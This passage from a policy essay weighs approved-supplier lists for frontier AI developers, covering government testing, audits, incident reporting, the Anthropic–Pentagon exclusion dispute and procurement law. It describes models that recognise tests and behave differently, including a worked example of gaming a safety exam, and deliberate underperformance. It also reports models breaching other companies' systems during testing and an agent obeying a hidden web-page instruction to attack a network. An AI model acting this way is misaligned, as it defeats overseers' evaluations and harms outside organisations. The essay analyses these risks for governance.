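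The companies in the interviews had at most 200 employees and sold finished products, so frontier developers might do better. They certainly have more to report. But much of what they report is whether they have followed their own safety rules, and they can change those rules. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that over the past two years all three leading developers have weakened their own safety promises or found ways around them. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that wants safety reviews before release, so it has a stake in this argument.)

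### Tests by the government

When a government tests a model, it chooses the tests. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It tests mainly for abilities that would help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. CAISI has no permanent basis in law.

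CAISI is also small and unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By November 2026 it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent head, and it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said a White House office had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that officials could tone down findings to suit the industry, while others hope closer ties to the president will bring more money. Outsiders can't tell who is right while the results stay unpublished.

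In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help GSA evaluate the models on USAi, GSA's trial platform for agency staff. MeriTalk reported that CAISI would choose and interpret benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and do some of the testing itself. The two agencies also plan to write guidelines for testing a system before an agency adopts it and to build tools for measuring it afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026).

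This brings safety testing closer to purchasing, but the announcement covers performance, security and functionality in agencies' daily work, not harm to people outside the agencies. It sets no minimum score that a model must reach before agencies can buy it.

President Trump ordered a separate testing process on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) tells officials to develop a classified way of measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", the organisations that get it early. The order says it does not authorise a mandatory licence.

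The label "covered" depends on how capable a model is, not on how careful its developer is. Two equally capable models would both get the label, even if only one developer guarded its model well. A government that excluded every developer with a covered model would shut out the developers of the most capable models, however careful they were.

Officials finished the framework for this process in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). People briefed on White House meetings about the framework said it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Companies the White House hadn't invited didn't know what was in it. If contracts ever depended on this review, Birch could prepare for it, but Cedar, the twelve-person company, would have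 to guess what it required.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider has the job of catching errors. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models and government agencies still make the final decision. These centres already do secret technical work for the Defense Department and don't depend on developers for money.

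Such centres could find a flaw in a test without publishing its questions. They would be less useful against political pressure, because the government funds them. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which would let companies see why officials chose one applicant over another.

Some secrecy about the questions is still useful because it makes specific questions harder to prepare for. In July 2026 NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, launched a platform that grades models on data it does not share (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). However, a model may still recognise that it is being tested.

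### Models that recognise a test

Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* for a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. This is a problem for examiners if the model then behaves differently. A model might refuse a dangerous request during a test but grant it in ordinary use, or hide a skill by deliberately doing badly. It might also behave worse in a test because it has concluded that a simulation has no real consequences.

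The most recent measurements come from *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). Two of the researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. The team collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models in real use, including coding sessions and conversations with the public. They showed these records to 12 models and asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. They chose the questions separately for each model because a question that worked well with one sometimes worked poorly with another.

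The study's score, known as AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model in the study scored higher than the company's older ones. All three companies have since released newer models, which may well be better at recognizing test records.

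A model that scores 0.89 at telling tests from real conversations could pass an examination it should fail. Suppose it correctly identifies 70% of tests and mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests, which is roughly what that score allows. Suppose also that it refuses every dangerous request when it classifies a conversation as a test, and otherwise helps with 5% of them. It will then help with 1.5% of dangerous requests in the test (5% of the 30% it mistakes for real) and 4.5% in actual use. If the limit is 2%, the model passes even though its real failure rate is more than twice that.

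That calculation assumes the worst about how the model uses its judgment that it is being tested, which Li and colleagues did not measure. They asked models whether a record came from a test, so their scores don't show how often a model would consider that possibility unprompted. The scores also depend on the choice of records. Among real-use records written by six models, which model wrote a record accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed.

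Other research does suggest that models behave differently when they suspect a test. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and concludes that different benchmarks measure different kinds of awareness. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that the effect on behaviour depends on how a model thinks about the test, so an overall rate of awareness is a poor guide to that effect. An examiner therefore can't correct a test score for awareness by subtracting a standard amount.

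A developer may benefit from this without trying to cheat. Li and colleagues note that, according to Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate at which the model said it suspected it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. The disclosure is believable because it makes Anthropic's other test results look less reliable. If a government removed companies from its approved list over such disclosures, companies would probably make fewer of them.

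### What an audit can add

An audit examines the company as well as its models, so it can find problems even when a model behaves well in a short test. Auditors might discover that managers released a model before the safety team had finished its work, or that the company gave examiners a version with stricter filters than the one it sells.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mostly judge only a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation.

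Level 1 is the highest level anyone reaches today, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. It would give auditors more non-public information and require them to rely less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

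A government that required level 3 for its approved list today would therefore have no eligible suppliers. If it required level 1, a determined developer could still distort the evidence. Level 2 seems to be the most a government could require soon, but auditors still couldn't be sure that the developer hadn't misled them.

Auditors also need a reason to be strict. FedRAMP, the federal review of cloud services, had trouble with assessors whose clients were the companies they assessed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want standard terms to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also recommend a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Many of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they know the practical difficulties but could also gain from more demand for audits.

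Even an honest audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodically examining things that change slowly like management practices, automatically monitoring systems that change quickly, and starting a new review after a major release or a serious incident. An audit would lapse when one of its main assumptions stopped being true. This would suit a list of approved developers better than certificates with fixed expiry dates would, although agencies would need to know what to do when an audit lapsed.

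It's also unclear who would measure developers' safety. ARI argues that no independent private market for this kind of assurance exists yet, so the government will have to provide it at first. A testing centre with $10 million a year would struggle to assess every frontier developer.

### What counts as an incident?

Incident records show what went wrong outside planned measurements, so they are less likely to be distorted by a model that behaves better when tested. But companies may differ in what they count as an incident. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant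 actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach the limits its operator has set. A "near-miss" is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

An eligibility rule could borrow these definitions, but companies could argue about how they apply. Suppose Birch's agent reads a web page where a criminal has hidden an instruction to break into a supplier's network, and the agent obeys. Under the document's definitions, this is an instructed action, so the break-in would not count mainly as a control incident, although the damage to the supplier would be the same. If a place on the list depended on the number of control incidents, Birch would have a strong reason to look for a hidden instruction to blame.

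The developer also holds most of the evidence. A victim may notice a break-in, but often only the developer's records can show which agent was responsible and what its instructions were. The ten practices include notifying the government, but they are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### A rule that would have excluded almost everyone

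Suppose a government refuses to buy from any developer if one of its models entered an outside organisation's systems without permission in the past year. This looks like a good rule because it is based on a real event instead of a promise, and most people would agree that a safe developer's models shouldn't break into other companies' systems.

In early August 2026, Meta became the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. The rule would exclude all three. Google had made no such disclosure by then, but a single one would exclude it too.

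With all four excluded, agencies would lose most of the leading American models. Officials would probably waive the rule, as agencies waived strict security requirements when the Orange Book was in use. If Google alone passed, agencies would have one large supplier that they couldn't do without. Officials might instead allow each developer two break-ins a year, but they would choose that number knowing which companies it would exclude. A fixed threshold is most credible when a government sets it before knowing who will fail, but the government is also most likely to set it too high or too low at that point.

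Ranking developers would avoid an empty list, because one of them always comes first. But an unsafe company can top the ranking if all its rivals are worse, and the ranking depends on how hard each company has looked for safety problems. The figures below are invented.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test runs in the year | 100,000 | 5,000 | 200 |
| Break-ins found | 4 | 1 | 0 |
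| Break-ins per 100,000 runs | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Result under the fixed rule | Excluded | Excluded | Eligible |
| Rank by number of break-ins | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Rank by rate | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

Alder ranks last by number of break-ins but ahead of Birch by rate. The rate is fairer, but only if the companies run similar tests. A thousand runs in which an agent tries to hack a practice network are much riskier than a thousand in which it fills in spreadsheets. Cedar ranks first on both measures, but its 200 runs are almost no evidence that it is safer. If its agents caused break-ins at the same rate as Birch's, 200 runs would have only about a 4% chance of including one. Its model might also be too weak to break into anything.

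Chance also matters when the numbers are this small. If two equally careful developers that test equally often have three break-ins between them, there is a one in four chance that one of them had all three.

The rule's worst effect is that it discourages disclosure. Suppose Birch discovers a break-in that nobody else has noticed. Its place on the list is worth $100 million a year, and it would lose that place for a year if it reported the break-in. If it concealed the break-in, it would have a 20% chance of being found out and excluded for the same year-long period. Concealment therefore has an expected cost of $20 million, while reporting has a certain cost of $100 million. To make reporting less expensive, the government would have to penalize concealment by more than $500 million. If reporting led only to a $10 million review, a penalty of just over $50 million would be enough.

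Heavy penalties for concealing break-ins wouldn't affect a developer that never looked for them. Birch could monitor its agents less closely, or stop running its most realistic tests, and then truthfully report that it knew of no break-ins. The transplant hospitals were similarly tempted to protect their scores by avoiding risky patients. The breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta became known because the companies tested their models and disclosed what had happened, and a government should want developers to do both.

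### When are imperfect measures good enough?

Supporters of approved lists can reply that officials only need to keep out the bad developers, not rank the best ones. A crude measure may be good enough for that, just as doctors routinely use imperfect tests.

Suppose 100 companies apply to join an approved list and 20 of them have poor safety practices. A test that fails 60% of the poor companies and, by mistake, 5% of the adequate ones would reject 12 poor companies and four adequate ones. Of the 84 that pass, eight would be poor, so the share of poor companies would fall from 20% to just under 10%, even though the test misses 40% of them.

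The reply works best when companies differ widely and examiners can check the evidence themselves. If a company won't let anyone test its model, has no results of its own, or sells a chatbot that readily gives testers detailed help with a weapon, officials can reject it without a precise score. A bad result is also usually more informative than a good one. An unsafe model may pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested, but that wouldn't explain why a model gave a tester dangerous help.

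The reply is much weaker for the few companies at the frontier. They all run tests and publish reports, and three of them have disclosed the same kind of breach, so they would get similar results on a crude measure. If officials can approve only three developers and four apply, they will have to choose based on small differences in evidence that the developers largely supplied.

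## What does the Anthropic case show about the power to exclude a supplier?

In March 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had not failed a safety test. One federal court ruled that officials had illegally punished the company for criticising them. Another upheld a separate exclusion under a broader law and said the Pentagon did not have to show bad motive by the company. As the law stands, officials can therefore treat a developer's safety limits as a reason to exclude it. We don't yet know whether this has made other developers less careful.

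### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024. The fullest account of what followed is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms of use for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

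At first, officials did not treat these limits as a danger. They gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude passed the federal cloud security review at its highest level. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon then asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two limits.

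Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company's testing showed that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, thought a supplier should not restrict lawful operations. On 9 January 2026 he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. GSA's March draft clause for civilian agencies used similar wording.

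Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

### From a deadline to a ban

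Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies with no combat role, including the federal housing finance regulator, cut the company off too.

The Pentagon did the formal paperwork afterwards. On 2 March Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo describing the risk. Hegseth issued the designation the next day under two laws, and Anthropic received the letters on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

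Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic told the court that it could not access a model once the model was running on Pentagon systems, and that the Pentagon had to test and approve any new version before it could replace the old one. The government offered no evidence against this. It argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version before delivering it.

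### Two laws against sabotage

The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that hostile actors could tamper with military computer systems. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. He must first consult procurement officials and determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which of those measures he considered.

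The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Mondaq, it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a system, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it. Agencies can use it to exclude a supplier from subcontracts as well as direct contracts. They must ordinarily give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first.

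A supplier has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under the newer law by petitioning the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore sued in two courts over the same events.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the ban on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims, without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute.

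Lin held that § 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage, but Anthropic had openly said what it would not accept. Many software suppliers could try to slip a harmful function into an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. In her view, only its questions and its public criticism of the Pentagon's terms distinguished Anthropic from other suppliers.

Officials had also skipped safeguards. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself. Neither the Pentagon's records nor its letters to Congress discussed any less intrusive measure. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

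Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by making a public example of Anthropic. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance", and Michael had counted its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk in his memo. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by banning it without first giving it a chance to respond.

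Lin ruled against the label, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

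According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a developer can be a supply chain risk because it trains its model to refuse certain requests, even if it does so openly and for good reasons. By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it.

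The majority asked only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use.

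Lin had drawn different conclusions from what appear to be the same incidents. The researchers worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked with officials to solve the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation, but Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

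The majority accepted that the Pentagon had skipped the notice procedure but considered the mistake harmless because hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. This reasoning protects a supplier least when an official has already made up his mind. The majority may still have been right about Hegseth, since the Pentagon kept defending the exclusion after its main technical claim had collapsed.

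The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It said the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. It saw no link between the exclusion and Anthropic's public advocacy, and concluded that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the newer law, like the older one, required malicious intent. At a hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

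### Can both rulings be right?

Both courts can be right about the laws themselves, because the D.C. Circuit majority relied on the broader wording of § 4713. It did not dispute that § 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none.

The two courts reached conflicting conclusions about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it was retaliating for Anthropic's speech, while the majority found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. They also disagreed about whether advance notice could have made a difference, with Lin thinking that Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had been better informed.

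On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to a different kind of threat. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026).

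The full court had not decided whether to take the case by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to do so because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for this prediction because they don't show how often the court declines to take such cases.

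Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own contracts, but contractors can't be sure what they have to do. In mid-October, Steptoe noted that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal order it needed to apply the exclusion broadly. Mondaq says contractors don't have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, and may generally keep using it for unrelated work. But the National Law Review advises defence contractors to treat the exclusion as already in effect. A cautious contractor might drop Claude altogether to avoid having to prove that it used Claude only for unrelated work.

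### The Pentagon's argument and its critics

The Pentagon is understandably concerned about having to contact a supplier during an operation, when soldiers can't wait for an answer. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

Limits might also be hidden inside the model. Sharon Swingle, a government lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit that the software could contain "red line" restrictions that officials didn't know about. Testing might not reveal them, because a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. And if the Pentagon cancelled only its own contract with Anthropic, Claude could still reach it inside other contractors' products. (Lin noted that Michael's memo had not given this reason and that ordinary procurement rules seemed to have ways of dealing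 with risky subcontractors.)

These are good reasons not to rely on Claude in combat, but weaker reasons to label Anthropic a security risk. Kelly Dunbar, the company's lawyer, argued that if a model doesn't meet the government's needs, the government can choose not to buy it. Any developer's model could contain a hidden refusal. The original ban also covered civilian agencies and private business unrelated to the military.

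Officials' later behaviour is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. The government's lawyers, however, argued that the continuing contract talks showed officials were not punishing Anthropic for its speech, because otherwise they would have stopped negotiating when the company spoke out publicly. Lin thought officials might have been willing to make a deal quietly after punishing the company in public.

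Critics worry most that other developers could be excluded next. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the ruling troubling and warns of uncertainty for contractors, though CCIA is a trade association of technology companies and had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. According to the National Law Review, the government could also now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A developer that trained its model to refuse dangerous hacking requests could risk exclusion if the Pentagon wanted a model that would carry them out.

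Exclusion can also make a safety limit far more expensive to keep. Suppose Alder, one of the frontier developers in the earlier example, believes that a limit on its model saves it $100 million a year by preventing accidents and lawsuits. If the Pentagon responds to the limit by canceling a contract that earns Alder $50 million a year, the limit is still worth keeping. But if the Pentagon also bars Alder from other contractors' products, which earn it another $150 million a year, keeping the limit costs $200 million a year, and Alder would probably give it up.

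Anthropic expected the broad ban to cost it far more than the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. It told the California court that the ban would at least halve its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted it, worried about the ban. Anthropic made these estimates for a lawsuit, and the government pointed out that the company's revenue grew in the spring. But Lin had blocked the broad ban by then, so the growth doesn't show what the ban would have cost.

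### Did rivals change their terms?

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI around the time the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. But Amodei ran a competitor that was losing the Pentagon as a customer, so his opinion isn't good evidence of what the contract required.

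None of this shows that a rival loosened its limits. Some developers may never have had similar limits, and others may have protected the same ones differently. If a rival did loosen its limits, Hegseth's January order could also explain why, because a developer might have accepted "any lawful use" to win a contract even if it did not fear exclusion.

Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing developers' Pentagon contracts before 9 January, between then and 27 February, and afterwards, and by checking the terms for private customers. If a developer relaxed only its Pentagon terms in January, the contract rule would be the more likely cause. Changes that began in March would more likely come from fear of exclusion, especially if the developer had resisted the January rule.

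Even then, looser terms would not prove that models had become less safe. Anthropic's limits were promises in a contract, and the company couldn't enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude. A better test would be to give successive government versions of each model the same dangerous requests and see whether they help more often. Records of accidents and misuse would also be useful, if the Pentagon released them.

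Developers might also stop warning the government about their models' weaknesses. In a brief supporting Anthropic in the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies said the Pentagon's actions threatened to discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. They were predicting this effect and had not measured it. If they were right, the harm would be hard to find in any contract because it would consist of withheld warnings.

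### From an exclusion order to an approved list

The Pentagon's order excluded one company. Other developers could keep selling without passing any new safety examination, so the case can't show whether an approved list would make them safer. But officials who control a list could misuse it in similar ways, and they might be harder to catch.

To exclude Anthropic, Hegseth had to issue a decision and defend it in court, where the weaknesses of Michael's memo came out. If Claude had needed approval before the Pentagon could buy it, an official could have left the application pending or asked for one more test. Anthropic could have sued over the delay, but the reason for it would have been harder to prove.

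Michael assessed the risk a company posed while he was negotiating with it. An agency that both bought AI and approved developers would have the same conflict of interest, because it could withhold approval until a developer accepted its terms.

The grounds for approving a developer matter as much as who makes the decision. Hegseth's January order already works as an eligibility rule, because a developer that refuses to allow "any lawful use" can't get a Pentagon contract, however good its safety performance is. A list of approved developers could include the same condition.

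Court review helps an excluded supplier only if it comes in time. Anthropic won temporary relief in California in 17 days, but the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule and left the exclusion in force throughout.

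## Which rules keep approval tied to performance?

Approval is most likely to track safety if new firms can qualify at any time, if independent examiners repeat their tests as models change, and if officials have penalties they are willing to use. American, European and international rules already cover much of how firms get onto a list, but they offer much less guidance on what to do when a listed firm becomes less safe.

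### What US law already requires

In US federal procurement, 10 U.S.C. § 3243 limits the qualification requirements that defence agencies can set, and 41 U.S.C. § 3311 does the same for civilian agencies. Both define a qualification requirement as a test or other demonstration of quality that a firm must complete before it can win a contract. This definition would almost certainly cover a safety evaluation of an AI developer.

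The agency must explain in its written justification why firms have to meet the requirement before the award rather than after. It could easily do this for a test of whether a model helps people build weapons, but it would struggle to explain why a developer must hand over a year of incident reports before the award if the developer could supply them during the contract.

PolicyRisk's *Encouragement of New Competitors* reproduces the defence statute as it stood in September 2026. An agency must give any interested firm the full requirements in writing and promptly let it show that it meets them. If the agency hires outside testers, it should as far as possible choose ones that would not benefit from a shortage of qualified suppliers, so Alder could not run Cedar's test. If a firm fails, the agency must promptly give it specific reasons.

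An agency can waive most of these duties for up to two years if specifying the standards would be unreasonable, which officials could easily claim about AI safety. The defence statute bars the waiver only for lists of approved products. The regulation also bars it for lists of manufacturers and bidders, as Schwabe's *Part 9* (2025) shows, so only the regulation stops an agency from waiving the duties for a list of approved developers.

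Both statutes also discourage selective waivers. If an agency chooses not to enforce a requirement in one purchase, it can't enforce that requirement again without repeating the justification and the other steps, except in an emergency. Officials therefore can't easily drop a safety test for one developer in March and apply it to another in April.

The government pays for a small firm's testing only if the firm passes and fewer than two manufacturers are available to compete. A small AI developer would therefore get no help if three large developers were already on the approved list. In the earlier example, Cedar had a 40% chance of passing a $2 million examination and could expect about $1.4 million in profit before qualification costs. If the government refunded the examination only when Cedar passed, Cedar's expected costs would be $1.6 million, so it still wouldn't apply. If the government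 paid regardless of the result, Cedar's expected costs would fall to $400,000, so applying would be worthwhile.

In 2025, Congress made it easier to get defence agencies to pay for the tests by removing the condition that the new competition save enough money to repay their cost. The 2024 edition of the civilian statute on GovInfo, the government's publishing site, contains that condition. The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that a proposed regulation would exempt the Defense Department from the duty to pay, although the defence statute still imposes it.

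The recent overhaul of federal buying rules shortened the regulation but could not repeal the two statutes behind it. GSA's memo adopting the new text, *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 9* (Koses, 2025), lists both among the requirements it keeps. The Defense Department switched to the new text on 17 February 2026 (DoD, *Class Deviation*). Both agencies adopted it as a temporary measure. The government proposed a permanent version in September, which Wiley says makes "relatively modest" changes to the temporary one.

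### Lists that must admit every qualified firm

The WTO's procurement agreement lets buyers keep "multi-use lists" of qualified suppliers for many purchases. Suppliers may apply at any time, and the buyer must add all who qualify within a reasonably short time. If an unlisted supplier asks to take part in a particular purchase, the buyer must try to assess that supplier in time. The agreement also bars buyers from requiring suppliers to have already won a government contract, which would protect Cedar from one of the circular rules that keep newcomers out.

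These rules conflict with part of the case for approved lists. Supporters want few suppliers, so that each has a valuable place on the list to lose. A government that follows the agreement can keep a multi-use list short by setting a high standard, but it can't admit the best three suppliers and reject a fourth that also qualifies.

The European Union's 2014 procurement directive provides for dynamic purchasing systems, which are electronic lists of suppliers of commonly bought goods and services. Suppliers can apply at any time while a list is in use, there is no limit on their number, and they pay no fees. A buyer normally has ten working days to decide on an application, or 15 in justified cases. That is too short to examine a frontier developer thoroughly, so a government using such a system would have to let developers take the safety test earlier and submit the result with their application.

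Britain's Procurement Act 2023 provides for open supplier lists called dynamic markets, which must accept applications at any time and can't limit the number of members. Conditions for joining must be a proportionate way to check that a supplier has the legal and financial capacity and the technical ability to perform contracts. To make safety a condition, a buyer would have to argue that technical ability includes preventing harm to people outside the contract.

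The same act created a debarment list of suppliers that ministers have decided to exclude. Before adding a supplier, a minister must investigate and notify it, and the supplier then has eight working days to ask a court to suspend the decision. Each entry must state the ground for exclusion and when the exclusion is likely to end. Officials must also consider whether the supplier has fixed the problem, which gives an excluded firm a reason to improve.

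Poor performance is one possible ground, but it covers only a supplier's public contracts. Suppose Birch provides a reliable chatbot to a British ministry while the product it offers the public helps criminals attack hospitals. The ministry would have no poor performance to report. It might argue that Birch had committed professional misconduct, but a law written for safety would explicitly make this kind of harm a ground.

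### Opening the list and choosing the examiners

Keeping the list **open to applications at all times** prevents incumbents from being protected for years between application rounds. But entrants can still face a long queue, as in the earlier example, where incumbents took eight of an office's ten yearly examinations. The office could reserve four of those examinations for entrants, though two of the incumbents' models would then have to wait, and agencies would get those improvements later.

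Paying for every applicant's examination would also attract firms with little chance of passing. If each examination costs $2 million and only 40% of applicants pass, the government spends an average of $5 million for each firm it admits. It could use a cheap preliminary test to reject the weakest applicants first. It could also reserve the full examination for models that will do high-risk work.

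The **evaluator should be separate from the buyer**, to avoid the conflict of interest that arose in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But a separate evaluator may be too cautious, because its delays hurt other agencies. A deadline would help, but automatic approval at the deadline would reward applicants for withholding documents, and automatic refusal would let officials exclude a firm by doing nothing. Time should therefore count toward the deadline only while the evaluator has the documents it needs, and the applicant should have a right to go to court if the deadline passes without a decision.

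Examiners who are separate from the buyer can still depend on the industry. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. However, cooling-off periods would worsen the shortage of examiners.

### When should approval run out?

If approval expires every year, a developer has to keep earning it, and officials can let it lapse without starting a case. The seven-year review in the US statutes covers whether the requirement is still needed, not whether a particular supplier still meets it. An executive order tells officials to let rules that no statute requires expire after five years, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*. An AI safety list created by regulation alone could therefore expire while the developers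 on it were still planning how much to spend on safety.

Annual renewal can become a formality when agencies depend on the supplier. One remedy is for expiry to stop new orders first, while existing users keep the service for a limited time. Officials could then refuse a renewal without immediately halting services such as benefit payments, but agencies would still be using a model whose approval has lapsed.

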